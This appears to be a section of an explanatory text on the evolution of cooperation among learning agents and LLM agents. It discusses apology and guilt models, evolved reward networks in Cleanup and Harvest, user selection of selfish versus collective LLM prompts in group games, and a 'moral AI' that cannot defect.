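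If partners can sometimes detect fake apologies, apologisers can give up fewer points. In a long enough game, a faker that is believed with probability *p* = 0.95 would get away with 19 apologies on average before one failed, compared with only one at *p* = 0.5. Rosenstock and O'Connor measured how many starting populations ended up guilt-prone instead of defecting. The number was highest when each apology took 0.4 points from the apologiser at *p* = 0.95, and 0.2 points at *p* = 0.9. At the lower values of *p* that they tested, taking any points from apologisers made guilt less likely to spread, since detection was already enough to hold fakers back.

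In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, a population of guilt-prone players can resist small numbers of fakers or defectors over a wide range of settings, especially in long games. But a population of defectors is always stable too, so guilt may not evolve even where it would last once established. The model also assumes that the same players both apologise and forgive. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare this to a secret handshake by which cooperators recognise each other, and acknowledge that they haven't explained how the two habits came to be linked.

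### Evolving the reward function

In these models, evolution chooses among a few ready-made strategies. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, instead let evolution design the social term for agents that learned to play Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had two parts:

- A policy network chose its actions. It learned by reinforcement from the material payoff plus a social term.
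- A small reward network calculated the social term from the smoothed rewards of all five players. It stayed fixed during learning and changed only by evolution, through copying and small random mutations.

Copying depended on material returns, which included fines but not the social term. New agents also inherited what successful policies had learned.

When each agent had its own reward network and met the others at random, evolution didn't solve either dilemma. In Cleanup, the groups did no better than agents without a social term, whose total return was close to 0. In Harvest, they did moderately better than those agents, who collected 400 points.

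For example, suppose an agent gives up 20 apples to clean, and this produces 50 more apples, which all five agents share equally. The group gains 30 apples, but the cleaner loses 10 while each of the others gains 10, so evolution copies the reward networks of the agents that didn't clean.

Wang and colleagues first grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. They measured this by the time each agent had spent cleaning in Cleanup, and by how far its return was below average in Harvest. Grouped agents did very well when each had its own reward network. Grouping made no difference to agents without a social term in their reward, so to do well, agents needed both the grouping and a reward that responded to others.

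The second remedy kept random matching but gave all five players the same reward network for each episode. Evolution still selected policies by their individual returns, but it selected the reward network by the group's total return. In the example, a network that encourages cleaning is credited with the extra 30 apples, and no other reward network in the group can gain from that cleaning. These groups did as well as the ones matched by cooperativeness and the inequity-averse agents hand-designed by Hughes and colleagues.

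The best networks differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the network for Cleanup as simply rewarding an agent when others are rewarded. The one for Harvest had two large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because agents in that game also had to discourage others from overharvesting. A version that used agents' predicted future rewards did worse and was less stable, probably because those predictions were poor early in training.

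Sharing a reward network helps because the researchers removed competition between motives within each group and selected for the group's return. The experiment is good evidence that evolution can find a useful social term, but it doesn't show that such a term would survive if one player could switch to a selfish reward network. That player would gain just as the agents that didn't clean did.

### When designers give up control of the motive

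An organisation that runs a fleet of robots can give them all the same social weight and keep it fixed, even if a selfish robot in the same position would collect more. Material payoff then has no influence on which motives survive. The organisation can lose this protection unintentionally, for example by letting an automatic search adjust each robot's reward and keep the versions with the highest individual returns, the arrangement under which the individual reward networks failed.

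Designers also lose control when users choose the agents that earn most for them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three language models to write strategies for group games, using prompts that called for either a collective attitude, such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. The games were a public goods game, a collective risk game in which at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that players could exhaust. A population of 512 simulated users then compared results and tended to copy the model and attitude of those who had earned more.

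The table shows the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is the group's total reward on a scale from the worst possible (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

| Game | Groups of 4: collective prompts | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective prompts | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
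| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish prompts took over in large groups even though selection was fairly mild. A user with the lowest possible earnings copied one with the highest only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when their earnings were equal.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them contain only collective agents and do very well. If half of all users choose collective prompts, a collective agent in a group of 4 will have only collective partners one time in eight. In a group of 64, this practically never happens. Free-riding is also less tempting in a small public goods group, because a player that contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

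Cooperation didn't always depend on a collective prompt. In the shared resource game with groups of 4, 41 per cent of users ended up giving Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite selfish prompts. In small groups, its strategies preserved the resource fairly well whether the prompt was selfish or collective. The simulation assumes that users know what others earn and can switch freely, but brand loyalty or the trouble of switching would slow the spread of selfish prompts.

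*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes another experiment in which the choice of model mattered. Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a repeated donation game for ten generations. The top-earning half of each generation survived and advised newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and didn't rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. Selection may not have caused these trends, because a model may tend to write more or less generous strategies each time it makes new ones. A comparison in which earnings had no effect on survival would help separate the two explanations.

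Ao and Wu analysed how users' preferences might change when they can choose a "moral AI" that is unable to defect. Their example uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as the first example in this section. Some people are selfish, while others, called conditional cooperators, value mutual cooperation at 3 points more than its material payoff. Conditional cooperators cooperate only if they think their partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If they make up 40 per cent of the population and nobody can recognise them, everyone defects and earns 1 point.

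Suppose everyone can see which AI a partner uses. A conditional cooperator with an unrestricted AI will cooperate with a partner whose AI can't defect, which makes the restriction worth adopting. In this population, 70 per cent of conditional cooperators would adopt it. On average, conditional cooperators would then earn 1.31 points and selfish people 2.12, because selfish people keep an unrestricted AI and exploit those who can't defect. Everyone is better off than before, but selfishness spreads because selfish people earn more. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards 1/6, where nobody has a reason to adopt the moral AI. If people could see a partner's AI only half the time, the decline would stop at 1/3, because the restriction would be less attractive and fewer people would be exposed to exploitation.

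Letting people refuse partners can stop the decline. If everyone turns down partners with an unrestricted AI, even selfish people do best by adopting the restricted one, and everyone earns 3 points. Selection then no longer favours selfish people. But this outcome depends on what people expect from each other. Ao and Wu show that there are also equilibria in which selfish people still earn more.
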